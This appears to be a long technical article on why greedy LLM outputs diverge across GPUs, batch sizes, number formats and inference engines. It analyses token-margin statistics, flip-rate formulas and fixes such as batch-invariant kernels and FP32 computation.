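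ReproFuse also avoids autotuning by determining kernel settings from the matrix dimensions alone. Autotuning software times several settings on the machine it runs on and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran an autotuning search on each of the three GPUs, the selected settings matched across all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. Even on a single A100, repeating the search changed the selected settings for one shape, because two settings were almost equally fast.

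The most important setting is the number of segments, S, into which split-K cuts a sum. In ReproFuse, S depends only on K. One program adds up each segment from start to finish, and a second kernel then adds the S partial sums in order. With eight products and two segments, every GPU computes

(((p₁ + p₂) + p₃) + p₄) + (((p₅ + p₆) + p₇) + p₈)

For the same layer, a common rule that picks the number of segments S to keep all the cores busy would have chosen 2 on the A100, 8 on the L40S and 16 on the H100. Using atomic adds to sum the partial results in order of arrival is even less reproducible. In 15 of 18 tests, 50 runs on one GPU gave 50 different results.

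With all these rules in place, seven test multiplications gave identical bits on all three GPUs, whereas none did with LayerCast. Wherever two GPUs gave different results, 88 to 99 percent of the output numbers differed, but by no more than five millionths of the output's scale.

ReproFuse is 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast end to end, mainly because it reads the weights from memory in 16 bits and widens them only inside the GPU's registers. However, its kernels don't use the matrix units, so for the matrix shapes typical of text generation they take about 2.4 times as long as they would with those units in TF32.

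### The one remaining flip

The single divergence under ReproFuse occurred in Qwen3-4B's answer to a GSM8K problem, at one of 381,426 generated tokens. On the A100 and L40S, the most likely token led the second most likely by 0.0000038 nats, a few FP32 rounding steps. (A lead of 0.1 nats, the unit of natural logarithms, makes a token about 1.1 times as likely as the other.) On the H100, the two tokens tied exactly, and the software chose the one with the lower number in the vocabulary. The final answer was the same on all three GPUs.

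Cooper and colleagues traced the difference back through the model. In its first layer, the linear operation that prepares the inputs for attention gave identical bits on all three GPUs, but the attention kernel's output on the H100 differed from the other two by about 0.00000006. This difference grew in later layers until it exceeded the tiny margin. ReproFuse doesn't replace the attention kernel, and vLLM uses a different one on the H100.

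Attention is harder to fix than a linear layer. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes an attention kernel that uses three sums to compute the scores of the earlier tokens, the total of their exponentials, and the weighted output. The kernel processes the earlier tokens in blocks. For each block, it updates the highest score so far and rescales its running totals before adding the new terms, so the block boundaries can affect the rounding as well as how the terms are grouped.

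Results could differ even with identical blocks, because IEEE 754 doesn't specify exponentials to the last bit. According to Cankaya, NVIDIA GPUs compute them with lookup tables specific to each design, and the results can differ from the correctly rounded values by up to two units in the last place. The results are still predictable, and Cankaya recorded the hardware's output for every possible 32-bit input in a 4-gigabyte table, as part of a program that reproduces GPU inference to the last bit on an ordinary processor.

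### Margins near zero

As the last flip illustrates, a token flips when the numerical shift between two GPUs exceeds the token margin and favours the runner-up. Cooper and colleagues computed the shift and the margin from the stored log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for every token, so two tokens' log-probabilities differ by the same amount as their logits.

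Across 2.6 million positions, most margins were far too large for rounding to matter. The median was between 4 and 19 nats, depending on the model. But about 1 percent of positions were within 0.1 nats of a tie, and about 1 in 10,000 were within 0.001 nats. In other words, margins below 0.1 nats are spread almost evenly, and the share of positions with a margin below x is

P(g < x) ≈ ρx

where the density ρ is between 0.06 and 0.17 per nat.

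Margins shifted far more between GPUs in BF16 than with LayerCast or ReproFuse. The median shift in BF16 was 0.063 nats. With LayerCast, it was 0.000018 nats between the A100 and L40S and 0.000036 against the H100, but only 2 to 4 percent of margins were identical to the last bit. With ReproFuse, 98.4 percent were identical between the A100 and L40S, including practically all of those for Llama-3.2 and Qwen3. Against the H100, only 9.6 percent were identical, and the median shift was 0.0000079 nats.

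The BF16 figure is almost exactly one rounding step, since BF16 numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured the same step in a small Qwen model when they changed only the batch size. About half of the logit shifts they measured were zero, because the underlying error was too small to move a logit to the next BF16 number.

Flips occur where margins are about as small as the shifts, as expected if this mechanism is right. At the first differing token, the median margin was 0.125 nats in BF16 and between 0.000011 and 0.000074 nats in LayerCast. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found a median of 0.125 nats at BF16 flips.

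Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, tested another possible explanation, that outputs diverge where the model has accumulated an unusually large error. They ran TinyLlama-1.1B, a small open model, in BF16 and FP16 on the same hardware, and the outputs diverged on 59 of 100 GSM8K problems. The error accumulated over the model's 22 layers was no larger at steps where a token flipped than at other steps. The margins, however, were much smaller where outputs diverged. Of the 59 divergent outputs, 30 diverged at an exact tie in BF16, while the median margin in comparable outputs that agreed was 5.9 nats.

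### From one token to a whole output

Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a prediction. They treat margin and shift as independent of each other, which gives the probability p that a token flips between two GPUs:

p = ½ E[P(g < |Δ|)]

For each possible size of shift, the formula takes the chance that the margin is smaller, and then averages over all shifts. The half is there because only a shift towards the runner-up can flip the token. With margins spread evenly near zero, the formula becomes p ≈ ½ρ times the average size of the shift. An output of L tokens matches on the other GPU only if none of its tokens flips, so the expected share of divergent outputs is

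1 − (1 − p)^L

For example, if the density is 0.1 per nat and we use the median shifts as averages, p in BF16 is ½ × 0.1 × 0.063, or about 0.003. In LayerCast, p is about 0.0000009 between the A100 and L40S, and twice that against the H100.

| Output length | BF16 | LayerCast, A100 and L40S | LayerCast, against H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 47% | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96% | 0.09% | 0.18% |
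| 30,000 tokens | 100% | 2.7% | 5.3% |

This explains why long outputs almost always diverge in BF16, even though 997 of every 1,000 tokens are safe. The illustrative p is at the low end of the 0.3 to 1.3 percent of steps that *MarginGate* measured when only the batch size changed.

The formula also predicts where outputs diverge. If p is constant and outputs are long, the mean first-divergence position is about 1/p, or roughly 320 tokens for BF16 in the illustration. On AIME'24, where every problem diverged for Qwen3 and R1-Distill-Llama, the measured means were 204 and 208 tokens. These means imply a p of about 0.005, near the top of the range that densities of 0.06 to 0.17 allow.

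In LayerCast, p is so small that a flip is about equally likely anywhere in an output. Among the few outputs that diverge, the mean position of the first divergence should therefore be roughly half the output length. Cooper and colleagues describe LayerCast's divergences as both rarer and later, but once divergence is this rare, increasing precision further would make it rarer but not later.

### How well the prediction fits

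Felicio (2026) derived the same single-token rule in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, which studies the effect of compressing a model's weights. The measured flip rate was 0.93 to 1.09 times the predicted rate on each of five text collections. The factor of one half was also accurate, since 50.4 percent of shifts in the typical case went against the leading token. The single-token rule therefore works well even for disturbances much larger than a change of GPU.

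Predicting divergence over whole outputs is harder. Cooper and colleagues compared the predicted and measured shares of divergent problems for the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and method in which at least one problem diverged. The measured shares ranged from 0.08 to 100 percent, and Cooper and colleagues report a median ratio of predicted to measured divergence of 1.5.

The 1.5 is perhaps a typical error in either direction, so that predicting 50 percent when the truth is 75 would also count as 1.5. It can't be a simple median of predicted share divided by measured share. A prediction can't exceed 100 percent, so where 88.86 percent of problems diverged, the ratio can't exceed 1.13. The measured shares allow at most 8 of the 18 ratios to reach 1.5, and the median could be no higher than about 1.33. However it was calculated, an error of this size is small for shares that differ more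 than a thousandfold, but it doesn't show whether the formula tends to predict too much or too little.

Several things that the formula leaves out could push it in either direction:

- Shifts are somewhat smaller where the model is uncertain. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, they were 26 percent smaller at the steps with the most evenly spread probabilities than at those with the least. Flips happen at uncertain steps, so the formula overstates p.
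- Sometimes a third token overtakes the leader. Felicio found that swaps between the top two accounted for a median of 87 percent of flips under mild compression. Ignoring the rest understates p.
- Some problems have more near ties than others. If p is 0.001 for half the problems and 0.005 for the rest, 41 percent of 200-token outputs diverge, compared with 45 percent if p is 0.003 for all. Felicio also found that flips cluster within texts, so treating tokens as independent overstates how many outputs diverge.
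- The formula describes two GPUs, but the measured share covers three. With K machines, the relevant quantity is the gap between the highest and lowest of K shifted values. If these vary independently and follow a normal distribution, three machines give 1.5 times as many flips as two, and twelve give 2.9 times as many.

The near-even spread of margins is also only approximate in BF16, where logits fall on a coarse grid. Felicio found exact ties between the top two tokens at a median of 1.16 percent of steps, and no margins between zero and the first grid step.

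The density of near ties also differs between tasks. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) examines speculative decoding, where a model checks several proposed tokens in one pass instead of generating them one by one. Checking four at a time changed 90 of 150 outputs within 128 tokens in BF16. Margins of at most 0.25 nats occurred at 5.6 percent of positions on GSM8K and at 10.2 and 10.8 percent on two sets of school science questions, and divergence rates increased in the same order. A density measured on one benchmark may therefore predict divergence poorly on another.

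### The date in the prompt

A large gap between prediction and measurement can also reveal a mistake in the experiment. In Cooper and colleagues' runs, for example, a changed date in Llama-3.2's prompts caused up to 37.60 percent of them to diverge.

*chat template.jinja*, from a model derived from Llama 3.2, adds today's date to the prompt from the computer's clock unless the user supplies a date. If no clock function is available, it uses 26 July 2024. If the A100 runs finish before midnight and the H100 runs start after it, the change of date looks like an effect of the GPU. If midnight falls between two seeds, it looks like run-to-run variation. Even perfectly reproducible arithmetic would not prevent this, because the prompts differ.

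It is a little surprising that the share wasn't higher, because a changed prompt should move the logits much more than rounding does. Perhaps only some prompts received the second date. The other two models' templates don't include a date.

### Whether FP32 is enough

Cooper and colleagues conclude that there is "no safe precision short of exactness". Margins are spread evenly near zero, so making the shifts ten times smaller makes flips ten times rarer, but never impossible. The data support this down to about the size of LayerCast's shifts. Below that, the data are sparse, because at a density of 0.1 per nat, 2.6 million positions would include only about five margins under 0.00002 nats. Still, there is no obvious reason why a model's two best scores could not be even closer.

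Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, describe FP32 as giving near-perfect reproducibility. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, who found 320 flips in 32,640 steps in BF16 and none in FP32, call FP32 a valid way to get deterministic outputs. But the shifts in FP32 were about 6,900 times smaller, so only about 0.05 flips would be expected, and a test of this size can't distinguish very rare flips from none.

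Outputs do diverge in longer tests. On MATH500, at least 2.2 percent of R1-Distill-Qwen's outputs diverged in Yuan and colleagues' FP32 runs, compared with 0.40 percent of R1-Distill-Llama's in Cooper and colleagues' LayerCast runs. Yuan and colleagues compared twelve configurations instead of three, which should roughly double the share but explains only part of the gap. They also used a different model, varied the batch size and the number of GPUs, and allowed outputs of up to 32,768 tokens. The 0.40 percent figure is uncertain because it represents only two problems.

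Using FP32 for only part of the model can increase divergence. Du and colleagues brought BF16 and FP16 outputs closer together by recomputing the final layer in FP32 whenever the margin was below 0.001 nats. When they extended FP32 to earlier layers, the share of identical outputs fell from 63 to 44 percent. Yuan and colleagues and Cooper and colleagues report gains from using FP32 for all or nearly all of the computation.

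FP32 is nearly always enough for benchmark scores. Even if every divergent output under LayerCast had changed from right to wrong, none of Cooper and colleagues' scores would have moved by more than 0.51 percentage points. FP32 is much less adequate for an auditor who must reproduce a long record exactly, or for a software test that fails when any token changes. At the illustrative rates, a million tokens generated with LayerCast would have a 59 to 83 percent chance of containing at least one flip.

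ReproFuse meets the stricter standard only for some pairs of GPUs. Between the A100 and L40S, it made practically every margin identical for two of the three models. Against the H100, its median shift is less than five times smaller than LayerCast's, which at a density of 0.1 per nat means about one flip in 2.5 million tokens. Its near-perfect results there still depend, like LayerCast's, on small differences rarely flipping a token. Removing that dependence would require attention and the other remaining operations to have kernels that also give the same bits on every GPU.

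## Alone or in a batch: counting changed tokens step by step

When a model generates freely, a pair of outputs can show at most one informative token flip, because the two runs continue different texts after it. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead give the model a finished text, once alone and once in a batch, and check at every position whether the same token ranks first. The model always reads the next token from the fixed text, so a flip at one position doesn't change the text it reads at later ones.

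### What a fixed text gains and loses

The test uses every position in a fixed text and takes little compute. One pass over 256 tokens gives 255 predictions, whereas generation needs a separate step for each.

Fixed texts also avoid a bias in free generation, where unstable texts drop out of the count early. Suppose that half of all texts have a 0.1 percent chance of a flip at each token and the other half have a 0.5 percent chance. In outputs of 1,000 tokens, the stable texts contribute about 630 positions each before they diverge or end, and the unstable ones about 200. Dividing the number of first differences by the number of matching positions then gives only 0.2 percent, although the average chance across texts is 0.3 percent.

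The texts in a batch should have equal lengths, because software usually pads shorter ones, and padding can change the input. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers and varied only the settings used to run them. In full precision, changing the batch size changed no labels. Changing the amount of padding changed about one label in five for classifiers based on GPT-2, because padding on the left shifted the position number of every real token. Numbering only the real tokens removed the effect.

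The main drawback of a fixed text is that processing it is a different computation from generating it. A model processes an existing text in one pass over all its tokens (prefill). When it generates text, it processes one new token per request at each step (decode) and reuses stored results for the earlier tokens (the key-value cache). The matrices in prefill and decode have different shapes, so the kernels may add numbers in different orders.

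*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) measured this difference by interrupting generated texts and continuing them in two ways. Resuming from the stored results reproduced the next token's log-probability exactly at 61 to 94 percent of the interruption points, depending on the set-up, while feeding the same tokens in again did so at 2.6 to 5.7 percent. With batch-invariant kernels, both methods always reproduced it exactly.

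A perfect match on a fixed text therefore doesn't guarantee the same text in free generation. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) describes such failures when compressing a text into a short learned input. Training stops as soon as the right token ranks first at every position, even by a tiny margin. When the model generates from that input, one early flip can make the rest of the text diverge.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty checked that the numerical shifts are similar in size in prefill and decode. For one model, the 99.9th percentile was 0.25 in both. But a fixed text can't show whether a flip would have changed an answer.

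### 62 flips in 32,640 steps

Their protocol has three runs:

1. The model reads each text alone, and the researchers record the five highest logits at every position.
2. The model reads the same text alone again, as a control.
3. The model reads the text in a batch, and the researchers look up the logits of the tokens recorded in the first run.

Without the second run, an experimenter couldn't tell the effect of the batch from ordinary variation between runs. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that one model gave the same output for a prompt alone and in batches of 32 and 128, but a different output in a batch of 8, starting at token 58. When the experimenter later repeated the whole comparison five times, that model always gave the same text.

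With Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, in FP16, a batch of 32 changed the token at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19 percent. The control had no changes. All 62 changes were among the 1,405 steps with a token margin below 0.05, as expected if a token changes only when the shift is larger than the margin. The largest shift was 0.086, so the token could also have changed at a few steps with slightly wider margins.

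Near ties were common because the test texts came from Wikipedia and the model had no training in following instructions. About 8 percent of steps had margins below 0.1, compared with about 1 percent in the chat models that Cooper and colleagues tested on benchmark questions. Larger models don't remove the problem. On ordinary prose, two models with 7 billion parameters had margins below 4 at about 80 percent of steps, compared with 41 percent for a small instruction-tuned model answering GSM8K questions. Flip rates from different kinds of text are therefore hard to compare.

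The researchers repeated the test in three number formats on an L4 GPU. The 62 flips evidently came from an older T4, and the L4 produced 45 flips in the same format.

| Format | Smallest non-zero shift | Standard deviation of shifts | 99.9th percentile | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.000001 | 0.0000121 | 0.000055 | 0 |
| FP16 | 0.0078 | 0.0105 | 0.047 | 45 |
| BF16 | 0.0625 | 0.0837 | 0.375 | 320 |

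All three measures of the shift grow about 8-fold from FP16 to BF16, and the number of flips grows 7-fold. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, also found a roughly 8-fold increase, with a model 14 times larger. They gave the model 500 questions and compared its logits for the first token of each answer with those from an FP32 run. The largest logit change per question averaged 0.033 in FP16 and 0.257 in BF16.

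Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also report that shifts grow exactly 8,192-fold from FP32 to FP16, but this is the ratio of the smallest non-zero shifts, which are the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the two formats. The standard deviation of the shifts grows only about 870-fold. A typical shift is little more than one rounding step in FP16 but about 13 steps in FP32, where the steps are fine enough to show the error accumulated through the model. The researchers suggest converting shifts between formats by counting mantissa bits. This works between the two 16-bit formats, but converting from FP16 to FP32 would give shifts about nine times too small.

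### Accidental batch invariance

In some tests, batching had no effect. The table gives the percentage of positions at which the token margin changed when the instruction-tuned version of the same small model, running in BF16, processed a text in a batch instead of alone.

| Text length | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 53.8 | 54.8 | 54.8 |
| 288 tokens | 56.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |
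| 320 tokens | 54.1 | 54.3 | 0 |
| 384 tokens | 53.5 | 54.3 | 0 |
| 512 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty call this accidental batch invariance. When a model reads a batch of texts, most of its matrices have one row per token. A text of 256 tokens gives 256 rows alone and 8,192 in a batch of 32. The software chooses kernels by matrix size, and if the kernels for both sizes happen to add numbers in the same order, the results are identical. For texts of 512 tokens, this apparently happened at every batch size they tried. There is no simple threshold, since texts of 384 tokens matched in a batch of 32 but not in a batch of 16.

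Batching affects more than half of all positions in texts of 256 tokens, but it would appear harmless in a test that used only 512-token texts. The researchers therefore want flip rates reported with the sequence length and batch size. The 32,640 steps of the main test are consistent with 128 texts of 256 tokens, a length at which batching has an effect.

Whether the effect appears also depends on the hardware. On Apple's graphics processors, the same operations gave identical bits whether run alone or in a batch. The T4 showed no batch effect in BF16, a format it doesn't support natively.

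During generation, each request contributes one row per step regardless of how long its text is, so choosing a particular prompt length would not prevent differences in the generated tokens. The paper's abstract suggests that users could eliminate the differences by choosing the right sequence length, but its main text more sensibly treats the result as a warning about measurement.

### Whether larger batches are less stable

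Three studies give three different answers about batch size, because they measure different things.

| Study | What they compare | Effect of a larger batch |
|---|---|---|
| Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty | The same text alone and in a batch, on one GPU | Almost none from 2 to 64 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Different GPU types and counts at the same batch size | Slightly less spread at 32 than at 8 |
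| Fu and colleagues | Repeated runs with other requests in the batch | More spread from 2 to 16 |

In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test, the typical shift varied by only 3 percent between batches of 2 and 64. Any batch that changes the order of addition seems to cause about the same disturbance, regardless of batch size. The shift also varied little with position in the text, by about 5 percent.

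This is compatible with Yuan and colleagues' finding that smaller batches are less stable. Outputs from different GPUs can agree slightly more at a batch size of 32 than at 8, even if the outputs at both sizes differ equally from those of an unbatched run.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, studied token probabilities on four processors: NVIDIA's A100, RTX A6000 and H200, and Huawei's Ascend 910. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters in BF16 with batch sizes of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Each batch contained one of ten test questions, and randomly chosen questions filled the rest. Across 50 runs, they calculated the standard deviation and range of each candidate token's probability, stopping at the first position where any run diverged.

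The variation was similar for all four models and processors, and for four versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 barely changed, although the logits varied about equally in all cases. Fu and colleagues conclude that models differ in stability mainly because some have more near ties or write longer answers. They also suggest estimating a model's sensitivity from the probabilities in a single run.

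In their tests, the variation increased with batch size for every model and processor. They suggest competition for memory and changes in parallel execution as possible causes. These explanations fit poorly with other researchers' finding that results repeated exactly when the batch stayed the same. More likely, the other questions in the batch had different lengths, so the shapes of the computations changed from run to run. A batch of 16 can have more combinations than a batch of 2, and therefore more orders of addition. The spread over 50 runs would then grow even if each change of order caused a shift of the same typical size.

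### Flips while the model is writing

*MarginGate* measures flips during free generation, with a batch-invariant run as the reference. For BF16, the table gives flips as a percentage of the steps at which the two outputs still matched. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

| Benchmark | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
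| MATH500 | 1.16 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| HumanEval | 1.09 | 1.27 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's BF16 rate of 0.98 percent falls within this range of 0.3 to 1.3 percent. It is a better comparison than the 0.19 percent they use, which is their FP16 rate. When Wu and Xu changed only vLLM's batch size, from 1 to 50, the first token of the answer changed for 5 of 500 questions, which is a similar rate.

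The reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, has a higher rate of changed tokens than the other models on the two mathematics benchmarks, but a lower rate than Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval. This supports the view that reasoning models' outputs diverge so often largely because they are long.

Most batches in these tests held copies of a single prompt. The copies did not cause the flips, since Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate on MATH500 was 0.53 percent with different prompts in the batch and 0.48 percent with copies.

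In the *MarginGate* tests, differences in the key-value cache showed no upward trend before the first flip, then jumped at least 12-fold when the token changed. This is evidence against Yuan and colleagues' suggestion that small errors accumulate during generation until they change a token. A flip late in the text therefore requires only that the model reach another near tie, not a long build-up of error.

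Gond and colleagues measure two spans of matching tokens around a flip. The first consistent span ends at the first mismatch, and the second lies between the first and second mismatches. For most requests, the second span's length was close to zero.

The LLM-42 system uses the fixed-text comparison to serve models reproducibly. The model first writes a short stretch, for example 32 or 64 tokens, in whatever batch the server is running. A checking pass then processes the stretch in a batch of fixed shape. At the first token where the two differ, the system keeps the checking pass's token, discards everything after it and resumes from there. Users can turn this on for individual requests. With it on for one request among eleven, the server produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 415 in SGLang's deterministic mode, which slowed down all eleven.

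Each of these rollbacks marks a flip from a matching state, so counting them gives another estimate of the flip rate. The results for Llama-3.1-8B vary widely. When the server had all 4,096 requests from the start, it rolled back 3,351 times on prompts from scientific papers, or for about 0.4 percent of output tokens, and 96 times on ordinary chat conversations, or for about 0.01 percent. When similar conversations arrived at 12 per second, the system had to regenerate 6.8 percent of tokens, using stretches of 32 tokens. If a rollback discards half a stretch on average, the flip rate in that test was also about 0.4 percent.

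Changing how requests arrived therefore seems to have changed the flip rate more than 30-fold. When all requests were available at once, the batches may have been large enough for the software to add numbers in the same order as in the checking pass, which would be another case of accidental invariance. This is a guess, since there is no record of the kernels used, but it suggests that a flip rate measured on a live server should be reported with the load.

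*MarginGate* reduces overhead by checking only steps with a small token margin. For Llama-3.1-8B, checking 18.6 percent of steps made every test output match the reference and slowed generation by 29 percent, compared with 65 percent for LLM-42. For the reasoning model, it had to check half of all steps and was slower than LLM-42.

Rounding does not easily explain the reasoning model's threshold. Some outputs still diverged until the system checked every margin below 16, at which the leading token is about 9 million times as likely as the runner-up. The largest logit change measured for this model was 3.9, which could reverse a margin of at most 7.8. In about 10 percent of its flips, the token from the other run was not among the top 50. Something else, such as a misalignment between the two runs, may have caused these cases. The thresholds also depend on few outputs. The reported percentages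 are consistent with a test of 120 outputs, and for Llama-3.1-8B, the results at a threshold of 2 and at the final threshold of 4 differ by only two outputs.

### Training for wider margins

Instead of changing the arithmetic, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to train a model to have fewer near ties. They added a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = usual loss + λ × max(0, m − g)

Here g is the token margin, m is the target margin, and λ, set to 1, is the weight of the penalty. The penalty increases the margin between the model's top two tokens until it reaches m, whichever of them is correct.

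They set m to twice the 99.9th percentile of the shift, reasoning that the leading logit could fall by that amount while the runner-up rises by the same amount. But they measured the shift in the margin, which already combines both movements, so the percentile itself would be enough. Still, twice the percentile gave the best trade-off for four of the six models they first tested.

For the main test, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K and compared it with the same model after ordinary training on the same data.

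| Target margin | Flips during generation | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 197 | 35.94% |
| 0.375 | 177 | 34.65% |
| 0.75 | 139 | 33.51% |
| 1.5 | 128 | 33.06% |

With the widest target, the share of outputs that differed between a single request and a batch of 32 fell from 53.8 to 38.1 percent. The paper reports a sample of 256 questions, but no whole number out of 256 produces either percentage. Both percentages fit a sample of 160, with 86 and then 61 divergent outputs. The accuracy figures cover all 1,319 test questions, so the loss of 2.9 points means 38 fewer correct answers.

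Training with the penalty made near ties rarer but left the hardware's shifts unchanged, so the remaining near ties were as fragile as before. The median margin at a flip was 0.125 with and without the penalty. The penalty's benefit did not carry over to other tasks. On a set of programming problems, the model trained with the penalty on GSM8K diverged slightly more often than the one trained without it. Ordinary training on the right kind of text also reduces flips, because it makes the model more confident. In one test, it reduced them by 22 percent while improving the model's predictions.

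## Five inference engines compared with one reference

Pape and colleagues ran five open models under five inference engines and compared every output with the one from Hugging Face's transformers library, their reference. The experiments described so far mostly kept the serving software fixed and changed the hardware, the batch or the number format.

The engines were vLLM, SGLang, LMDeploy, llama.cpp and Ollama. Every run used FP16, greedy decoding and a single H100. The batch size was one, so other requests couldn't affect the results. The output limit was 32,768 tokens for the two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3 Thinking 30B, and 2,048 for the other three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 30B.

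Each combination of model, engine and benchmark ran with twelve random seeds. Outside SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, most combinations got exactly the same score with every seed. The exceptions were vLLM with three of the models and LMDeploy with the two largest. On SimpleQA, scores varied slightly even for the reference, probably because the answers were graded by another language model, GPT-4o-mini. Most differences between engines are therefore repeatable, and averaging over more seeds would not remove them.

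The reference is slow, which is a practical reason not to use it for everything. With Qwen3 Thinking 30B, it generated about 13 tokens per second, compared with 152 for SGLang.

### How far the scores spread

The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores (five engines and the reference), in percentage points.

| Model | GSM8K | GPQA-Diamond | SimpleQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
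| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 4.08 | 0.40 | 3.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 3.54 | 0.83 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 5.30 | 0.38 | 2.57 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16.60 | 8.59 | 1.00 | 5.71 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.38 | 3.45 | 1.37 | 5.71 |

GSM8K scores differ widely for two of the five models. Ollama has the lowest score for both, with 61.87 percent for R1-Distill-Qwen, against 78.47 for the reference, and 74.30 percent for Llama 3.1, against 84.23. For each of the other three models, all six scores lie within 0.4 points of each other.

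If 20 percent of grades flipped between any two engines, with no tendency to help or hurt, the formula for independent flips gives a typical gap between the highest and lowest of six scores of 2.2 points on the 1,319 questions of GSM8K, 5.7 points on the 198 of GPQA and 6.1 points on LiveCodeBench, whose scores are consistent with 175 problems. Even if every grade were a coin toss, the typical gap on GSM8K would be only 3.5 points. Gaps of 10 and 17 points therefore need a cause that pushes many answers in the same direction, while most of the gaps on GPQA and LiveCodeBench are small enough to arise without one.

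In 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, the five models ranked in the same order as under the reference. The exception was GPQA under LMDeploy, where R1-Distill-Qwen beat Qwen3 4B by one question but lost to it by five under the reference. No engine was best in every case. The reference had the best average rank, but vLLM would have the best if GSM8K were left out.

### A range is not a standard deviation

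The 16.6 points are a maximum minus a minimum, whereas the 9.15 points that Yuan and colleagues found on AIME'24 are a standard deviation. Putting the two side by side would suggest that engines matter more than hardware, but the comparison reverses when both results use the same measure:

| Result | Scores | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, GSM8K, engines | 6 | 16.6 | 6.6 |
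| R1-Distill-Qwen, AIME'24, hardware and batch size | 12 | 33.3 | 9.15 |

No fixed factor converts the range of a set of scores into their standard deviation. For six scores, the range can be anywhere from 1.8 to 3.2 times the standard deviation. This ratio tends to grow with the number of scores, and for normally distributed scores it is typically 2.5 with six scores and 3.3 with twelve.

Even with the same measure, the benchmarks differ in size. Independent flips can produce a standard deviation of at most about 9.1 points on the 30 problems used for the hardware comparison and 1.4 points on the 1,319 used for the engine comparison. The hardware result is therefore at its limit, and the engine result is almost five times its limit.

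A single engine can also account for most of the range. Without Ollama, the range for R1-Distill-Qwen on GSM8K falls from 16.6 to 4.9 points, and most of the remainder comes from LMDeploy.

### Positions measured from a reference

When each engine is compared with a reference, it has its own first-divergence position for each question. The earliest of the five positions is also where the six outputs first differ. It can't be determined from each engine's average, because different engines may diverge first on different questions.

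The first-divergence positions for one question also partly show how the engines differ from each other. If one engine departs from the reference at token 40 and another at token 200, the two differ from each other at token 40, because the second still matches the reference there. But if both depart at token 40, they may have picked the same new token, and their full outputs may be identical. All five engines can therefore have early positions even when they agree with each other and only transformers, the reference, differs.

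The normalised score also depends on the reference's length, because it divides the position by the length of the longer output. The two outputs' lengths can differ greatly. On GPQA, R1-Distill-Qwen's outputs were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter under Ollama than under the reference.

Pape and colleagues report that reasoning models diverge much earlier than other models, especially on difficult benchmarks such as GPQA. Their charts plot the normalised score, which is lower for longer outputs even when the first mismatch is at the same token. In the BF16 results of Yuan and colleagues, reasoning models and other models both first diverged after about 50 tokens. The only early position that Pape and colleagues single out is from a model without long reasoning, Llama 3.1 under Ollama, which diverged from the reference as early as the 12th token on GPQA.

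### What the disagreement rate adds

For R1-Distill-Qwen on GSM8K, 361 of Ollama's 1,319 final predictions differed from the reference's, a disagreement rate of 27.37 percent. Ollama answered 219 fewer questions correctly than the reference did.

Together, these numbers limit how many grades can have changed. At least 219 answers went from right to wrong. The remaining 142 changes could include at most 71 more of these, because each would need a change from wrong to right to offset it. Between 219 and 290 answers therefore went from right to wrong, at most 71 went from wrong to right, and the graded flip rate was between 16.6 and 27.4 percent.

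If 361 changes had been equally likely to help or hurt, the typical net change would have been about 19 questions. The net loss was 219 questions, which suggests a systematic cause. Neither the disagreement rate nor the divergence position alone would have shown this.

Disagreement rates, like first-divergence positions, depend on the reference. Two engines that each disagree with the reference on 10 percent of questions could agree with each other on every question, or disagree on as many as 20 percent.

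### Why divergence doesn't identify its cause

A first divergence at the 12th token is suspiciously early for rounding. When Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware and batch size for the same model in FP16, its outputs on three benchmarks first diverged after 134 to 285 tokens on average. But rounding can change the output wherever two tokens are nearly tied, which can happen at any position, so one early mismatch is weak evidence of another cause. A late mismatch could also come from a changed decoding rule, which may have no visible effect until it overturns a close choice.

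The size of the numerical differences before the first mismatch is more informative. Pape and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of the top token over the part of each output that matched the reference. For most engines, the root mean square difference from the reference was below 0.01, about the size of an FP16 rounding step for typical logits. Some configurations had much larger differences, as one would expect if the engine had received a different prompt.

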